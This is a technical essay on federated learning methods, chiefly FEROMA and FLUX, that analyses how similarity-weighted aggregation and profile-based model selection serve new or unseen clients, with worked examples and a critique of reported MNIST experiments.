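Suppose four hospitals took part in the previous round, two with 1.5-tesla scanners and two with 3-tesla ones. A client with a 1.5-tesla scanner has profile distances of 0.2, 0.3, 2.0 and 2.5 to them. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.819, 0.741, 0.135 and 0.082. Dividing each by their sum, 1.777, gives weights of about 0.46, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.25 removes the last two hospitals, and rescaling the remaining weights gives 0.525 and 0.475. If a parameter has the values 2.0, 2.2, 4.0 and 4.4 in the four models, the client receives 0.525 × 2.0 + 0.475 × 2.2 ≈ 2.10. Without the threshold it would receive 2.35, and an equal average would give it 3.15.

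FEROMA copes with drift because the formula does not use client identity. If hospital A switches to a 3-tesla scanner between two rounds, its new profile is close to those of the 3-tesla hospitals, so hospital A starts the next round mostly from their models instead of its own outdated one.

The published pseudocode multiplies every term of the average by $p_k$, the receiving client's share of the data. An implementation that followed this literally would shrink every model parameter by the same factor, to a twentieth of its value with 20 equal clients. The intended method is probably to weight each contributing model by its own client's share of the data and then rescale, since the text says that the similarity weights can be combined with FedAvg's.

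The example uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Li and colleagues' experiments use cosine distance during training and Euclidean distance at test time, which did slightly better than the three alternatives on a set of clothing images. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and lies between 0 and 2, so with it the most similar client gets at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the least similar one.

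In practice the preference may be much weaker. Suppose 5 of 20 clients match the receiving client perfectly and the other 15 are at a cosine distance of 0.5. Each of the 5 gets a weight of 0.071 and each of the 15 gets 0.043, so the dissimilar clients supply about 65 per cent of the average. A threshold of 0.05 would remove all 15.

Li and colleagues found that switching on the threshold hardly changed accuracy in most settings, although one would expect a large effect. They set it to the average weight, which is 0.05 for 20 clients. In the hardest MNIST setting with uneven labels, the threshold lowered accuracy from 80.1 to 68.7 per cent, but results there varied by ten points or more between runs. Their main MNIST results for differences in $P(X)$ match the figures without a threshold to the last digit, so those experiments apparently did not use one. If the weights were as even as in the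 example, much of the specialisation must have come from the two passes each client makes over its own data after every averaging step.

### Clustered, personalised or global averaging

Existing federated methods usually use one kind of averaging, chosen in advance, either within fixed clusters, for each client separately, or over all clients. In FEROMA, the weights determine the kind of averaging, which can differ between clients and between rounds. The table shows four cases with four previous clients and a threshold of 0.25.

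| Profile distances | Weights | After the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.46, 0.42, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.525, 0.475, 0, 0 | Clustered: two similar clients share a model |
| 0.1, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5 | 0.73, 0.11, 0.09, 0.07 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Personalised: one model passes on unchanged |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Global: a plain average of all four |
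| 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.276, 0.249, 0.249, 0.226 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Personalised, by a hair |

The four clients are almost equally similar in each of the last two rows, yet with this threshold, changing three distances by 0.1 or 0.2 replaces a global average with a copy of a single model. A threshold somewhat below the average weight would avoid this.

The formula does not quite match Li and colleagues' description of global averaging as a fallback for a client that resembles nobody. Because the weights add up to 1, the largest of $n$ weights is always at least $1/n$. If the threshold is the average weight, which is also $1/n$, at least one weight always meets it and the fallback is never used. A higher threshold triggers the fallback when all the weights are small, but this happens when the distances are roughly equal, even if they are all short. A client at distance 0.1 from all four others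 gets the same weights as one at distance 5 from all four.

Whether a fixed threshold works also depends on the number of clients. If ten clients have identical profiles, none can get a weight above 0.1, so a threshold of 0.25 would discard all ten. Tying the threshold to the average weight solves this problem, and Li and colleagues leave better ways of setting it to future work.

FEROMA also comes with a convergence analysis for periods in which no client's data drift. The aggregation weights form a matrix $W_t$, with a row for each receiving client and a column for each contributing one. The analysis assumes that this matrix is symmetric, that its rows and columns all add up to 1, and that repeated averaging draws all clients' models towards one common average. Softmax guarantees only that the rows add up to 1. The third assumption also rules out lasting clusters, because two groups of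 clients that always give each other's models zero weight never approach a common average. The guarantee therefore covers FEROMA when it behaves like global averaging, where profiles matter least.

### Assigning a model to a client without labels

After the last round, the server keeps each participating client's model together with its profile. A new client runs its unlabelled inputs through the shared network and projection and computes the ten overall means and ten overall variances. It can't compute the per-class statistics, so for MNIST it sends 20 of the 220 numbers. The server compares them with the same 20 numbers in each stored profile and picks the nearest:

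$$j^* = \arg\min_j\, \lVert d'_{\text{new}} - d'_j \rVert,$$

where $d_j$ is client $j$'s profile from the last round and the prime marks the label-free part of a profile. The new client uses model $j^*$ as it is, without any further training.

The server sends the new client a single model, last trained by another client, although it could average models using the same weights as in training. Lin and colleagues' results on personalised models suggest this is risky. If the nearest training hospital had no examples of a rare tumour type, its last round of local training lowered the model's score for that type, so the new hospital receives a model that is more likely to miss it.

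A single model also can't be right for every part of a mixed dataset. Suppose hospital A has a 1.5-tesla scanner and hospital B has a 3-tesla one. One of the ten projected numbers has mean 0 at A and mean 4 at B, with variance 1 at both. A new hospital takes 40 per cent of its scans at 1.5 tesla and 60 per cent at 3 tesla, so its mean is 2.4 and its variance is 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 4² = 4.84. On this number alone, its distance is 4.5 to A and 4.2 to B, so it gets B's model for all its scans. If that model errs on 5 per cent of 3-tesla scans and 20 per cent of 1.5-tesla scans, the new hospital's error rate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per cent. Choosing a model for each scan might reduce it to 5 per cent.

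The method also needs a batch of test data. The noise in step 4 shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, and Li and colleagues' clients typically had more than 300. A client with 30 would need ten times as much noise for the same level of privacy, and its means would be less reliable even before the noise is added. A clinic that wants a prediction for its first patient has no profile for the method to use.

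The server cannot detect a difference in $P(Y|X)$ from unlabelled inputs, so for that kind of shift Li and colleagues give it 20 labelled test examples per class for choosing the model.

### FLUX uses clusters instead of weights

FLUX, the method of Fenoglio and colleagues, uses nearly the same profile but sorts clients into fixed groups. The server groups the clients once, then trains a separate model in each group with FedAvg. FLUX therefore has no built-in way to handle drift, although Fenoglio and colleagues suggest that the server could repeat the clustering whenever some clients' data change.

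FLUX groups clients with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points within a given radius of each other and does not need the number of clusters in advance. To set the radius, FLUX sorts the clients' distances to their second-nearest neighbours and looks for the bend in the resulting curve. A client without close neighbours becomes its own cluster. The method still needs some prior knowledge, because it multiplies the radius by a scaling factor that differs between datasets.

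For a new client, FLUX computes the same label-free means and variances as FEROMA. It then assigns the client the model of the cluster whose centre is nearest to these values. A cluster's centre is the average of its members' label-free profiles.

FLUX and FEROMA can choose different models for the same client. Suppose each profile is a single number, with one cluster at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another at 7.0 and 7.2. The centres are 2 and 7.1. A new client at 4.6 is 2.6 from the first centre and 2.5 from the second, so FLUX gives it the second cluster's model. FEROMA gives it the model of the client at 4, which is 0.6 away. FEROMA's choice looks better here, because the centre of a long, thin cluster is far from its edges. But FEROMA may assign the model of a single client that has little data or whose profile is similar only by chance, whereas a FLUX model is trained by every client in the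 cluster.

FLUX depends on finding the right groups. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) compared FLUX's clusters with the true groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. On skin-lesion images grouped by medical centre, FLUX scored 0.83 and reached 72.6 per cent accuracy, against 68.3 for FedAvg. On handwritten characters that some clients had rotated, it scored 0.02 and reached 49.9 per cent accuracy, against 60.8 for FedAvg.

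The second result is surprising because rotation changes $P(X)$, which the label-free part of the profile describes. FLUX must have split the clients in some other way, possibly by handwriting, or into groups too small to train on. If it had put them all into one cluster, it would have been the same as FedAvg and had the same accuracy. CFL, an older method that groups clients by their models' parameters, did much better on the rotated characters, with an index of 0.53, but scored 0.00 on the skin lesions.

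### What happens outside the training support?

Adding the same constant $c$ to every distance leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because $e^{-c}$ cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(D_j + c)}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-(D_{j'} + c)}} = \frac{e^{-D_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-D_{j'}}}.$$

Distances of 0, 2 and 4 give weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and so do distances of 10, 12 and 14. The nearest model therefore gets about 87 per cent of the weight whether the client matches another exactly or is far from all of them. The threshold does not help because it applies to the weights, which don't reflect how far away the nearest client is.

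A poor match does limited damage during training, because the client then trains the model on its own labelled data. A new client at test time doesn't do this. The server always returns the closest model, however distant, and neither FEROMA nor FLUX includes a step that could report that no model fits. A hospital with a 0.5-tesla scanner would receive the model of the training hospital with the most similar profile, even if the two profiles were very different.

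Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly design FEROMA for distributions outside those covered in training, though its accuracy fell only slightly in their MNIST test with unseen clients. They argue that choosing from a varied set of models gives an unseen client a better start than a single global model would. The earlier two-hospital example shows that the nearest model can do better than the average for a client outside the range of the training clients, but can do worse for one between them. In that example, a weight's best value is 2.0 for hospital A and 4.0 for hospital B, and the extra error is the squared distance from the best value. For a new hospital with a stronger scanner and a best value of 6.0, B's model has an extra error of 4, while the equal average, 3.0, has an extra error of 9. For a hospital with a 2-tesla scanner and a best value of 2.8, A's model has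 an extra error of 0.64, while the average has an extra error of 0.04.

The server has the distances between training clients' profiles, so it could also flag a new client whose profile is further from all of the training profiles than they usually are from each other. FLUX already has such a threshold, its clustering radius, but uses it only to isolate outlying clients during training, not to check new ones. The radius would need recalibrating for this because it applies to full profiles, and a new client has only the label-free part.

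Even a well-calibrated limit would lead to both false alarms and missed cases. The hospital with two scanners had distances of 4.5 and 4.2 to hospitals A and B, which are only 4.0 apart. An alarm set at 4.0 would go off for this hospital, although all its scans are of familiar kinds. Cases could be missed because the shared network has learned to represent the differences that mattered for the training clients. If a new kind of image differs in some other way, the network or the projection may discard that difference, and the client's profile will then look familiar even if the model fails on its images.

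### Models that the last round leaves behind

The server can also lack a model and profile for a distribution that some client had during training, because FEROMA keeps only those from the last round. If a hospital with a 0.5-tesla scanner trained in rounds 7 to 12 and then left, its training may still influence other clients' averaged models, but the hospital's own model is gone.

Frequent drift can make such gaps common. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, there are 20 clients, and each client's images have one of four rotations and one of three colours, giving 12 possible combinations. If each client drew its combination for the last round independently and with equal chances, the probability that no client had a given combination would be (11/12)²⁰, or about 18 per cent. On average, about two of the 12 combinations would have no model. In a large project on phones, where only a small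 sample of devices takes part in each round, rare distributions would be missing most of the time.

Li and colleagues also propose saving models during training. The server could store a model and its profile whenever the model performs acceptably on validation data, or it could periodically save models in sparsely populated regions of the profile space so that rare distributions stay available. They have not tested either method. Storing all the models from 20 clients over 20 rounds would take only about 100 megabytes for the small MNIST network, but almost 140 gigabytes for an image model with 86 million parameters. For large models, this is a good reason to save only the rare ones.

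Saved models raise two further problems. First, a model from round 8 has had 12 fewer rounds of training than one from round 20, so the nearest model may no longer be the most accurate, and the server would have to weigh similarity against age. Second, if the server updates the latent bounds or the shared network during training, the projection changes, so a profile from round 8 is no longer in the same space as new profiles and can't be compared with them.

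## How does accuracy change as the share of unseen clients rises?

Once a model is trained and no longer changes, its average accuracy falls in a straight line as the share of unseen clients rises. The slope is the difference between its accuracy on seen clients and its accuracy on unseen ones, so the two ends of the line give almost all the information in it. Li and colleagues measured such a curve on handwritten digits. FedAvg's accuracy was 20.2 percentage points lower when all clients were unseen than when none were, and FEROMA's was 1.9 points lower. This is a good result for profile-based aggregation, but the unseen digits were probably not very different from the training digits.

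### The unseen-rate experiment

Li and colleagues trained both methods on MNIST for 20 rounds with 20 clients, at the middle of their three levels of difference between clients. They varied the unseen rate, the share of test clients whose data distribution matched no training client's. Each accuracy in the table is an average over three drift settings, in which clients' data changed 5, 10 or 20 times during training. The "line" columns show the values on a straight line between the results at the lowest and highest unseen rates. The lead is in percentage points and all other figures are in per cent.

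| Unseen rate | FedAvg | FedAvg, line | FEROMA | FEROMA, line | FEROMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.25 ± 4.45 | 73.25 | 86.70 ± 1.56 | 86.70 | 13.45 |
| 20 | 69.12 ± 2.84 | 69.21 | 86.12 ± 1.28 | 86.32 | 17.00 |
| 40 | 65.20 ± 0.76 | 65.17 | 85.79 ± 1.39 | 85.94 | 20.59 |
| 60 | 62.60 ± 0.31 | 61.13 | 85.10 ± 0.09 | 85.56 | 22.50 |
| 80 | 59.59 ± 0.78 | 57.09 | 84.98 ± 0.05 | 85.18 | 25.39 |
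| 100 | 53.05 ± 4.17 | 53.05 | 84.80 ± 0.12 | 84.80 | 31.75 |

FEROMA already leads by 13.45 points with no unseen clients. The lead grows by 18.3 points as the share of unseen clients rises, and only this growth comes from how the two methods handle unseen data. FEROMA loses 1.9 points, which is barely more than the spread of its result with no unseen clients, so its true loss could be close to zero or about twice the measured loss.

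Li and colleagues argue that their main experiments also test unseen distributions, because clients' data drift and the test data differ from the last training round. The test distributions seem unlikely to be unseen in the setting with 12 combinations of rotation and colour. Even with the fewest drifts, 20 clients with five distributions each make 100 draws. If the draws are independent and all combinations equally likely, the chance that a given combination never appears in training is (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. Test clients may have had distributions missing from the last round, but hardly any missing from training altogether. For shifts in $P(Y|X)$, Li and colleagues deliberately kept the test distributions the same as in the last round. The experiment in the table is therefore their only direct test of unseen clients.

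### Why the line is straight

Let $u$ be the unseen rate, and let $A_{\text{seen}}$ and $A_{\text{unseen}}$ be a model's average accuracies on the two groups of clients. The average over all test clients is

$$A(u) = (1-u)\,A_{\text{seen}} + u\,A_{\text{unseen}} = A_{\text{seen}} - u\,(A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}}).$$

This follows from arithmetic for any fixed model. It also holds for FEROMA, because its stored models are fixed and the choice of model for one new client does not depend on the others.

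With FedAvg's accuracies at unseen rates of 0 and 100 per cent, the formula predicts 73.25 − 0.2 × 20.20 = 69.21 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent, and 65.17 at 40 per cent. The measured values are 69.12 and 65.20. At 60 and 80 per cent, FedAvg did 1.5 and 2.5 points better than predicted. Its accuracy then fell by 6.5 points between 80 and 100 per cent, compared with 2.6 to 4.1 points in each earlier step. The value at 100 per cent has a spread of 4.17, so the steeper drop may be due to chance in that one measurement. A line fitted to all six values falls by 18.9 points from 0 to 100 per cent and passes within 1.5 points of each value.

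The spreads are harder to reconcile with the formula. Suppose the ± values are standard deviations over the same training runs, and Li and colleagues changed only the mixture of test clients. With 80 per cent unseen clients, seen clients would contribute 0.2 × 4.45 = 0.89 to FedAvg's spread and unseen clients 0.8 × 4.17 = 3.34. Even if accuracy on the two groups always moved in opposite directions, the spread would be 2.4, but the reported spread is 0.78. Similarly, FEROMA's spread at 60 per cent should be at least 0.55, but it is reported as 0.09. The most likely explanation is that each unseen rate had its own runs or its own draw of clients. In that case, the points do not come from one fixed model and need not lie on a line.

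The formula is useful for choosing between two models. Suppose model 1 has 90 per cent accuracy on seen clients and 60 on unseen ones, while model 2 has 85 and 75. Model 1 leads by 5 points on seen clients and trails by 15 on unseen ones, so their overall accuracy is equal at $u$ = 5 / (5 + 15) = 25 per cent. A hospital network would get higher accuracy from model 1 if it expects a tenth of its future members to be unseen, and from model 2 if it expects half. In Li and colleagues' experiment, FEROMA is more accurate than FedAvg on both seen and unseen clients, so it leads at every value of $u$.

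### When the line bends

Accuracy may not fall in a straight line if the training set changes along with the test set. In a pool of 20 hospitals where the unseen ones are those left out of training, raising the unseen rate from 20 to 60 per cent cuts the number of training hospitals from 16 to 8, which also makes the model worse on unseen data. If accuracy on seen hospitals stays at 75 per cent while accuracy on unseen ones falls from 60 to 55 to 50 per cent, the average falls from 72 to 67 to 60 per cent, with the second drop larger than the first. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on new clients rose as more clients took part in training. FedAvg's steep last drop in the table fits this pattern, but the large spread there makes it weak evidence.

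The order in which unseen clients enter the test can also change the slope of the accuracy curve. Suppose that 8 of 20 unseen clients have images in a new colour, which lowers the model's accuracy on them by 5 points, and the other 12 have images at a new angle, which lowers it by 35. If a tester adds the colour clients first, four at a time, average accuracy falls by 1 point at each of the first two steps and by 7 at each of the last three. If the clients were added in random order, it would fall by about 4.6 points at each step. The first curve might seem to show that the model breaks down once the share of unseen clients passes 40 per cent, but the drop steepens there only because the angle clients start to enter the test.

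The drop in accuracy also depends on how the average weights clients. Lin and colleagues weight each client's local accuracy by the size of its test set, so $u$ must then be the share of test examples that come from unseen clients. If 4 unseen clients have 100 examples each and 16 seen clients have 400 each, unseen clients are 20 per cent of the clients but only 6 per cent of the examples. A 20-point accuracy gap between seen and unseen clients would then lower the score by 1.2 points, instead of the 4 points it would lose if all clients counted equally.

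The average for the worst-off clients falls faster than the overall average when the first unseen clients join. Lin and colleagues report both the overall average accuracy and the average for the worst quarter of clients. Suppose, for simplicity, that every seen client scores 73.25 per cent and every unseen client 53.05, which are FedAvg's two end values. Among 20 clients, the worst quarter is five clients. When 20 per cent of clients are unseen, four of these five are unseen, so their average is 57.1 per cent, while the overall average is 69.2. At 25 per cent, the worst quarter's average reaches 53.05 and stays there as more unseen clients join. An operator who has promised every hospital a minimum accuracy therefore faces nearly the full drop in accuracy among its worst-off clients once the first few unseen hospitals join.

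Median accuracy can stay the same as the share of unseen clients rises, even when the lowest accuracies fall. On EMNIST digits, Yuan and colleagues found that the client at the 25th percentile had perfect accuracy among both participating and new clients. The median would therefore be 100 per cent for any mixture of the two groups, while the 5th percentile would fall from 100 to 91.7 per cent as new clients replaced participating ones.

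### Which kind of shift did the experiment use?

Li and colleagues do not say which kind of distribution shift they used in this experiment, but it can be inferred from their main results. The next table gives their MNIST accuracies for each kind of shift at the same medium level, averaged over the same three drift settings.

| Kind of shift | FedAvg | FEROMA |
|---|---|---|
| $P(X)$ | 73.37 | 86.57 |
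| $P(Y)$ | 82.69 | 97.91 |
| $P(Y\mid X)$, with the correct model given | 64.69 | 88.93 |
| $P(X\mid Y)$ | 73.78 | 88.71 |
| Average of all four | 73.63 | 90.53 |
| Unseen-rate experiment at 0 per cent | 73.25 | 86.70 |

Only the $P(X)$ row is within 0.2 points of the experiment in both columns. FedAvg's score also fits the average of all four kinds of difference, but FEROMA's is almost 4 points below that average. Even if FEROMA chose its models for $P(Y|X)$ from a few labelled examples, the four-way average would be 88.2, still too high. The experiment therefore probably covered only differences in $P(X)$, the kind that a profile without labels describes best. The match is not conclusive, because the nearest alternative, $P(X|Y)$, is only 2 points away for FEROMA.

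For $P(X)$ shifts at the medium level, a client's digits are either upright or upside down, and red, green or blue, which makes six possible distributions. In the ordinary experiments, all of a client's images have the same rotation and colour.

These rotations change more than $P(X)$, because an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9. FedAvg uses one model for all orientations, so it can confuse the two digits, whereas FEROMA can give a client a model trained mostly on digits of the right orientation. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of MNIST. If they were impossible to tell apart and both orientations were equally common, a single model would get half of them wrong and lose about 10 points of accuracy. Handwritten sixes and nines differ somewhat in other ways, so the real loss is probably smaller, but it could still explain a good part of FEROMA's 13-point lead at an unseen rate of zero.

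### Between the training cases or beyond them?

Li and colleagues do not report which distributions they kept out of training. There are at least three possibilities, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

- They may have withheld a pairing, such as red and upside down, while training clients still held red upright digits and blue upside-down ones. Both properties are then familiar and only the combination is new.
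- They may have withheld a colour. The shapes are then familiar, but the network receives them through a different colour channel.
- They may have tested on digits turned by 90 or 270 degrees, which the medium level does not include.

All three lie outside the training support under the mixture definition. Interpolating the angle instead puts 90 degrees halfway between 0 and 180, and 270 halfway between 180 and 360. Every angle lies between two training angles, because rotations form a circle. So an experiment with rotations can't test clients beyond the end of a range, such as a hospital with a much weaker scanner.

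The accuracy figures make the third possibility unlikely. FEROMA's accuracy is 86.0 per cent at the high level of shift, where training clients hold digits at all four angles, and 84.8 per cent with only unseen clients. If those unseen clients had sideways digits and no model had trained on any, then training on sideways digits would raise accuracy by only about one point. Such a small gain is unlikely for a small network with no built-in tolerance for rotation. More likely, each unseen client shared an important property with some training clients, and the server used the client's profile to find a model that had learned it.

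FEROMA still has a real advantage in that case. Hospitals often differ in several ways at once, and a new hospital may well combine a familiar scanner with a familiar patient group in a way no training hospital did. The server should then pick the model that matches the new hospital on the property that matters most. But the nearly flat accuracy in this experiment is not evidence that FEROMA can handle a kind of image that no client has held.

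### What would make the test harder?

FedAvg is a weak baseline for this kind of shift. In the ordinary $P(X)$ experiments at the medium level, FedAvg averaged 73.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.4 for the clustering method CFL and 83.2 for CoLA, which adapts models during testing. FEROMA led FedAvg by 13.2 points there, but CoLA by only 3.3. Li and colleagues did not include CFL or CoLA when they varied the unseen rate, so their results don't show whether the accuracy of these methods would fall as steeply as FedAvg's or as gradually as FEROMA's.

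A simpler control is also missing, in which the server would give each unseen client the final model of a random training client. If this did nearly as well as choosing the model by nearest profile, FEROMA's accuracy on unseen clients would come from how it trains its models rather than how it assigns them. A large difference would show that profiles can be used to find relevant models even for distributions that were absent from training.

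MNIST is also an easy dataset, and FEROMA's lead is smaller on natural data. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. With all four styles in training, FEROMA averaged 42.4 per cent and FedAvg 41.0. Li and colleagues could have left out one style at a time, which would have given four unseen-client tests without artificial rotation or colouring. The 1.4-point lead on seen styles gives no strong reason to expect the 32-point lead from MNIST to reappear on an unseen style.

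The most useful addition would be each unseen client's accuracy and its distance from the nearest training profile. An average loss of 1.9 points could mean that all 20 clients lose about 2 points each, or that 19 lose nothing and one loses 38. Choosing which new clients the server should flag would require knowing how accuracy falls with distance. The unseen rate can't show this, because it counts a client with slightly unusual images the same as one whose images resemble nothing in training.

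### Slopes from other studies

A study with one fixed group of held-out clients does not measure accuracy at several shares of unseen clients. If the model stays the same, however, its accuracies on seen and held-out clients are enough to determine a line relating accuracy to that share. The next table compares Li and colleagues' results with those for the held-out clients of Yuan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Marfoq and colleagues, in that order. Only the first two rows involve clients chosen because their distributions were unseen. The vessel figures are Dice scores and the rest are accuracies, all in per cent.

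| Data and method | Seen or participating clients | Unseen or new clients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedAvg | 73.25 | 53.05 | −20.2 |
| MNIST, FEROMA | 86.70 | 84.80 | −1.9 |
| EMNIST digits, one global model | 99.6 | 98.9 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one global model | 57.2 | 54.2 | −3.0 |
| Retinal vessels (ARIA), FedAvg | 73.0 | 63.4 | −9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, FedEM | 44.1 | 47.5 | +3.4 |

A single global model lost 20 points on Li and colleagues' unseen clients but at most 3 on Yuan and colleagues' new ones. The main reason is probably that Yuan and colleagues drew their new clients from the same pool as the participants. The loss at a given share of unseen clients in one study therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. If 40 per cent of a model's users are new, its overall accuracy might fall by 8 points based on the first row of the table, or by about 1 point based on the fourth.

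The slope can even have the opposite sign. Marfoq and colleagues trained FedEM, their mixture method, on 80 per cent of the clients and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the new clients scored 3.4 points higher than the old ones, which Marfoq and colleagues call unexpected. By the formula, replacing old clients with new ones would raise the average. The new clients may have had easier data. The new clients also fitted only their mixing proportions, which leaves less room for overfitting than the old clients had. FedEM's new clients did at least as well as they would have with FedAvg's global model, but they needed labels to do so. FedEM's slope is therefore not directly comparable with that of FEROMA, which works without labels here.

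## What other ways are there to match or build a model for a new client?

Alternatives to choosing a model by profile include letting the new client try several models, mixing models, feeding the client's statistics into one shared model, and generating new weights. The main methods from 2019 to 2022 need labelled data from the new client, but two methods from 2026, RIPPLE and FRAMP, need no labels. Their tests on new clients changed only the mix of familiar classes, so we don't yet know how well they work on data outside the training support.

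### Trying models on labelled data

Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, introduced the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, or IFCA. The server keeps $k$ models and sends all of them to every client in the round. Client $i$ computes the average loss $F_i$ of each model on its own data and picks the lowest:

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\min_{j} F_i(\theta_j).$$

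The client trains that model and returns it, and the server averages the returned models within each group.

The loss depends on the correct label. Suppose model 1 gives a scan a 90 per cent probability of showing cancer and model 2 gives it 60 per cent. If the scan does show cancer, their cross-entropy losses are 0.11 and 0.51, so model 1 is the better choice. If it doesn't, the losses are 2.30 and 0.92, and model 2 is better. A client without labels has the same two predictions in both cases, so it can't tell which model has the lower loss.

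Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on MNIST digits in four rotations. With 200 images per client, it reached 95.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.7 per cent for a single global model. The test clients were new, but their digits had rotations seen in training, and each client chose its model using the labels of the same images on which its accuracy was measured.

IFCA also requires the number of groups to be set in advance and depends on good starting models. For linear models, the convergence proof assumes that each starting model is off by at most a quarter of the smallest distance between two true models. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) forms the initial groups from a matrix of similarities between clients instead. This improves the start, but clients still download every group's model in each round.

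*Clustered Federated Learning* (CFL; Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) starts with one model and splits the clients only if they need conflicting changes to it. In the earlier example, hospitals A and B have 900 and 100 scans, and their best values for some weight are 2.0 and 4.0. FedAvg settles at 2.2, where the slope of A's error is 2 × (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.4 and the slope of B's is 2 × (2.2 − 4.0) = −3.6. Weighted by data, the slopes cancel (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0), so the shared model stops improving, even though a lower weight would reduce A's error and a higher one would reduce B's. CFL detects this pattern from the clients' weight updates, separates clients whose updates point in different directions, and repeats the procedure within each group.

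The server stores the models as a tree, with the FedAvg model at the root. A new client downloads the root model and trains it briefly on its own labelled data. The server compares the resulting update with stored updates from the two branches, and the client moves to the branch whose updates are more similar. The client repeats this process at every level, downloading and training a model each time, until it reaches a model with no branches below it.

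This comparison uses the direction of an update but ignores its size, so it can assign a client to a poorly fitting model. A new hospital with a best value of 2.8 has a slope of −1.2 at the root, the same sign as B's, so it gets B's model, with an extra error of 1.44 instead of the root model's 0.36. Sattler and colleagues suggest that clients could switch between the more general and more specialised models on their path, but give no rule for when an unusual client should stop early.

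They found that about 20 images per client were enough for a correct split on MNIST, and about 500 on CIFAR-10. The groups in that experiment differed only in which two labels they had swapped. This is a difference in $P(Y|X)$, so it could not have been detected from unlabelled inputs.

*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2022) extended clustering to clients whose data change at different times. Its method, FedDrift, creates a new model when a client's loss rises past a threshold, and later merges similar models. FedDrift was about as accurate as an idealised algorithm that is given the true groups. *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) found that when clients' data also differed in other ways, FedDrift still created new models but failed to merge those with the same labelling rule. This may be because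 a rise in loss does not show what caused it.

FedDrift's threshold shows when no existing model fits a client, and FEROMA and FLUX have no equivalent. But the threshold applies to the loss, which an unlabelled client can't compute. ShiftEx, a later method, looks for changes in the inputs instead, which needs no labels. The server then reuses a stored expert model or trains a new one, but training a new one does need labels. A client that arrives after training with unlabelled data of a new kind therefore still has no suitable model.

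### Mixing several models

In FedEM, the mixture method of Marfoq and colleagues, a client finds its mixing proportions $\pi_m$ from labelled examples. It first computes how well each component model explains each example:

$$q_m(x,y) = \frac{\pi_m\, e^{-\ell_m(x,y)}}{\sum_{m'} \pi_{m'}\, e^{-\ell_{m'}(x,y)}},$$

where $\ell_m$ is component $m$'s loss. With the usual loss for classification, $e^{-\ell_m}$ is simply the probability that the component gives to the correct label. If two components start with equal proportions and give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their shares of this example are 0.75 and 0.25. The client averages these shares over all its examples to get new proportions, and repeats both steps until they settle.

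A new client has to download and run every component, and without labels it cannot adjust the proportions from their starting values. Fenoglio and colleagues say they assign each client to a single cluster in FLUX because using several models per client adds overhead and requires learning personal weights.

RIPPLE keeps the idea of a mixture but computes the proportions from unlabelled inputs. Licciardi (2026), in *RIPPLE in Still Water*, describes a procedure that places clients before training begins:

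1. The client condenses its images into one artificial image, $\hat x = \hat\mu + \sum_j \frac{\hat\lambda_j}{\sum_l \hat\lambda_l}\hat v_j$. Here $\hat\mu$ is the average image, and the $\hat v_j$ are the main directions in which the images vary, each weighted by its variance $\hat\lambda_j$.
2. It passes this image through a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of filters that measure patterns at several scales and orientations. The output changes little if the image moves or warps slightly. For CIFAR images it has 10,416 numbers, which the client sends to the server once.
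3. A network on the server turns these numbers into weights for, typically, ten cluster models. The weights add up to 1.
4. The client receives the weighted average of the cluster models. If it takes part in training, it trains this average, and the server applies its update to each cluster model in proportion to the weights. A new client uses the average as it is.

Licciardi trains the network in step 3 to produce cluster weights, using a labelled auxiliary dataset held by the server. The server draws random class proportions, samples images to match, and trains the network to recover the proportions from the wavelet numbers. On CIFAR-10, the ten cluster weights therefore estimate how common the ten classes are. On CIFAR-100, classes ten apart in the list share a cluster, whether or not they are similar.

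This design suits clients that differ in $P(Y)$. It is less obviously useful for hospitals with different scanners, because the training target contains no information about the scanner, so two hospitals with the same disease rates should get the same weights. Results on participating clients are consistent with this. On Office-Home, where clients differ mainly in visual style, the best RIPPLE variant scored 74.3 per cent and FedAvg 72.9, with spreads of 8 to 11 points. On landmark photographs divided by photographer, RIPPLE led by much more, scoring 51.8 per cent against 38.0 for FedAvg and 44.4 for IFCA. Hospitals would also need a labelled set of scans on the server, which may be hard to obtain for the same reasons they chose federated learning.

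Licciardi derives a bound on how far a client's wavelet numbers $\Phi_k$ can be from their ideal values $\Phi_k^*$:

$$\lVert\Phi_k - \Phi_k^*\rVert \le \epsilon_{\text{sample}} + \epsilon_{\text{shift}}.$$

The first term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so four times as many images halve it. The second depends on how much the client's images are displaced or warped, and more images don't reduce it. Going from this bound to good cluster weights requires assuming that the server's network is exactly right whenever the wavelet numbers are ideal. The proof covers only displacement and smooth warping, but a different scanner may change contrast and noise.

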